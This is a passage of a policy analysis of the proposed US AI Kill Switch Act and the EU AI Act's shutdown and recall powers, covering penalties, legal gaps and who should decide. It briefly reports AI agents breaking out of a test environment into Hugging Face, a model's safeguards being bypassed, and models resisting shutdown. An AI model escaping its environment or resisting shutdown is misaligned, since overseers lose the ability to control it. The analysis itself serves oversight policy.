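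A company that received a shutdown order would have to preserve the weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and the request would fail if the Secretary didn't answer. The order would stay in force during reconsideration, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the department had to respond. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

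Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. The higher penalty would be severe for a company near the revenue threshold, which might earn less than $1.4 million a day from the system. But a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from its system would take in more each day than the maximum penalty. For such a company, the Attorney General's power to seek a court order might matter more than the penalty.

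### A duty without a layer

The bill doesn't specify a layer for the shutdown. A company would end users' access at the gateway and probably reduce computing power at the orchestration layer, but it could stop inference at either one or by turning off the servers. DW reports that a company would disable or throttle technical processes rather than use a physical switch. The bill doesn't define "shut down," require several independent mechanisms or set a schedule for testing them. It also doesn't give the Secretary power to order a utility to disconnect a site.

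Leaving the method open makes sense because companies' systems differ widely, and the department could add detail in its rules. But a company might then satisfy the law with a gateway control that doesn't cover its internal tests.

In the Brown scenario, the bill might not reach anyone who could stop the agent. The mid-sized firm runs the agent but probably doesn't earn $500 million a year from it. The developer may be large enough for the bill to cover, but it gave up operational control when it licensed the weights. It's also unclear whether the firm's modified model would still count as the developer's technology. When it updated the definitions, the department would have to consider how companies make weights available, so it might close this gap before it mattered.

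PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, lists at least eleven cosponsors by October 5, two of them Republicans, and no roll-call votes.

### The incidents behind the bill

In the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill's sponsors point out that no law requires developers of powerful models to keep a working way to intervene. Lieu wants the federal government to have clear authority and a clear process for shutting down a rogue model. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will be able to release them sooner and sell them for riskier work. The release also cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is good evidence that the idea is popular, but much weaker evidence that voters would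 support each use of the capability.

The sponsors present the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach and to the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law." Neither event fits the draft neatly. A covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing," and OpenAI's agents were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face. The government's lawyers could argue that the agents left the test when they left its controlled environment, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue the opposite.

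The June case fits even less well. The government acted because people had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, not because the model had pursued a goal of its own or resisted a shutdown. Such a flaw doesn't seem to count as a covered incident unless it has already led to deaths or great economic damage. Officials facing the same situation might therefore use export law again.

### European powers

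The EU's AI Act gives some of this control to the people who use an AI system. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a safe halt with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and safety components in critical infrastructure. Unlike the US bill, this gives a switch to the party most likely to notice a fault first. But the switch stops only that application, and the underlying model can keep serving other applications.

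These duties haven't started yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July 2026.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where necessary and appropriate. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as preventing a product from reaching the market. Recall includes disabling a product that customers already have, so it is closer to a shutdown. However, a provider would have no practical way to recall a model whose weights anyone can download.

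Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could use these powers from August 2, 2026. It may first open a structured dialogue with the provider and can accept binding commitments instead of imposing a measure, so Article 93 seems better suited to a persistent risk than to an emergency. A provider that refuses a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. The daily US penalty would reach that amount after 30 days.

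Neither law would give officials their own shutdown switch. The government would order a shutdown, and the order would go through the company's lawyers and engineers.

### Whether a government should decide

Few people object to companies having a working off-switch, but the government's power to order its use is harder to settle. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), a Lawfare article by Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier, warns that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

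The June directive shows how much power officials already have. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also published by Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the Commerce Department probably relied on export regulations that let it impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, immediately and without public comment. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the June directive was the first time it had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

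Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but uncertain. Export rules fit weights best, but people who use a model through a gateway never receive them. Export law hasn't traditionally treated foreign use of American online software as an export, which is why the House passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access. A control on the weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company might need to fix the problem.

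The facts were disputed too. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those other models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the order.

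None of this proves that the order was retaliation, but the government published no standard for judging whether it had treated Anthropic as it would treat a competitor. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessments found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

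The AI Kill Switch Act would supply part of that framework, including listed grounds, a report to Congress and a route to court. But its definition of loss of control is broad. Software often does things its developer didn't intend, so an official who disliked a company could describe an ordinary malfunction as an unintended goal. The Secretary would not need an outside assessment or a judge's approval before making that finding. Requiring a judge to approve an order would make abuse harder but bring back some of the delay that Colgan and colleagues describe.

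An opinion article in CyberScoop warns that mandatory controls could create new weaknesses throughout digital infrastructure and, like Nvidia, compares them to the Clipper Chip. It argues instead for mandatory adversarial testing, stronger security requirements and clear rules on liability. The Clipper Chip comparison is only partly fair, because the bill gives the government no key or direct connection, and large providers can already suspend their models. But Nvidia's worry about hackers would still apply to any single control that stops a model everywhere.

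A mistaken or hostile shutdown does more harm as more services come to depend on AI. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, warns that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to protect against the risks. If a utility or hospital had built its work around one model, an order to shut down that model could interrupt its services, even if the order was meant to protect the public.

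The draft bill requires Homeland Security to consider this risk when it writes the rules for companies. The emergency section requires only that an order be proportionate to the incident. The company notifies users after it receives the order, so a hospital might get its notice as the model stops answering. Moving the hospital's work to an earlier version or a backup would avoid most of the disruption, but someone would have to prepare and test that backup before the order came.
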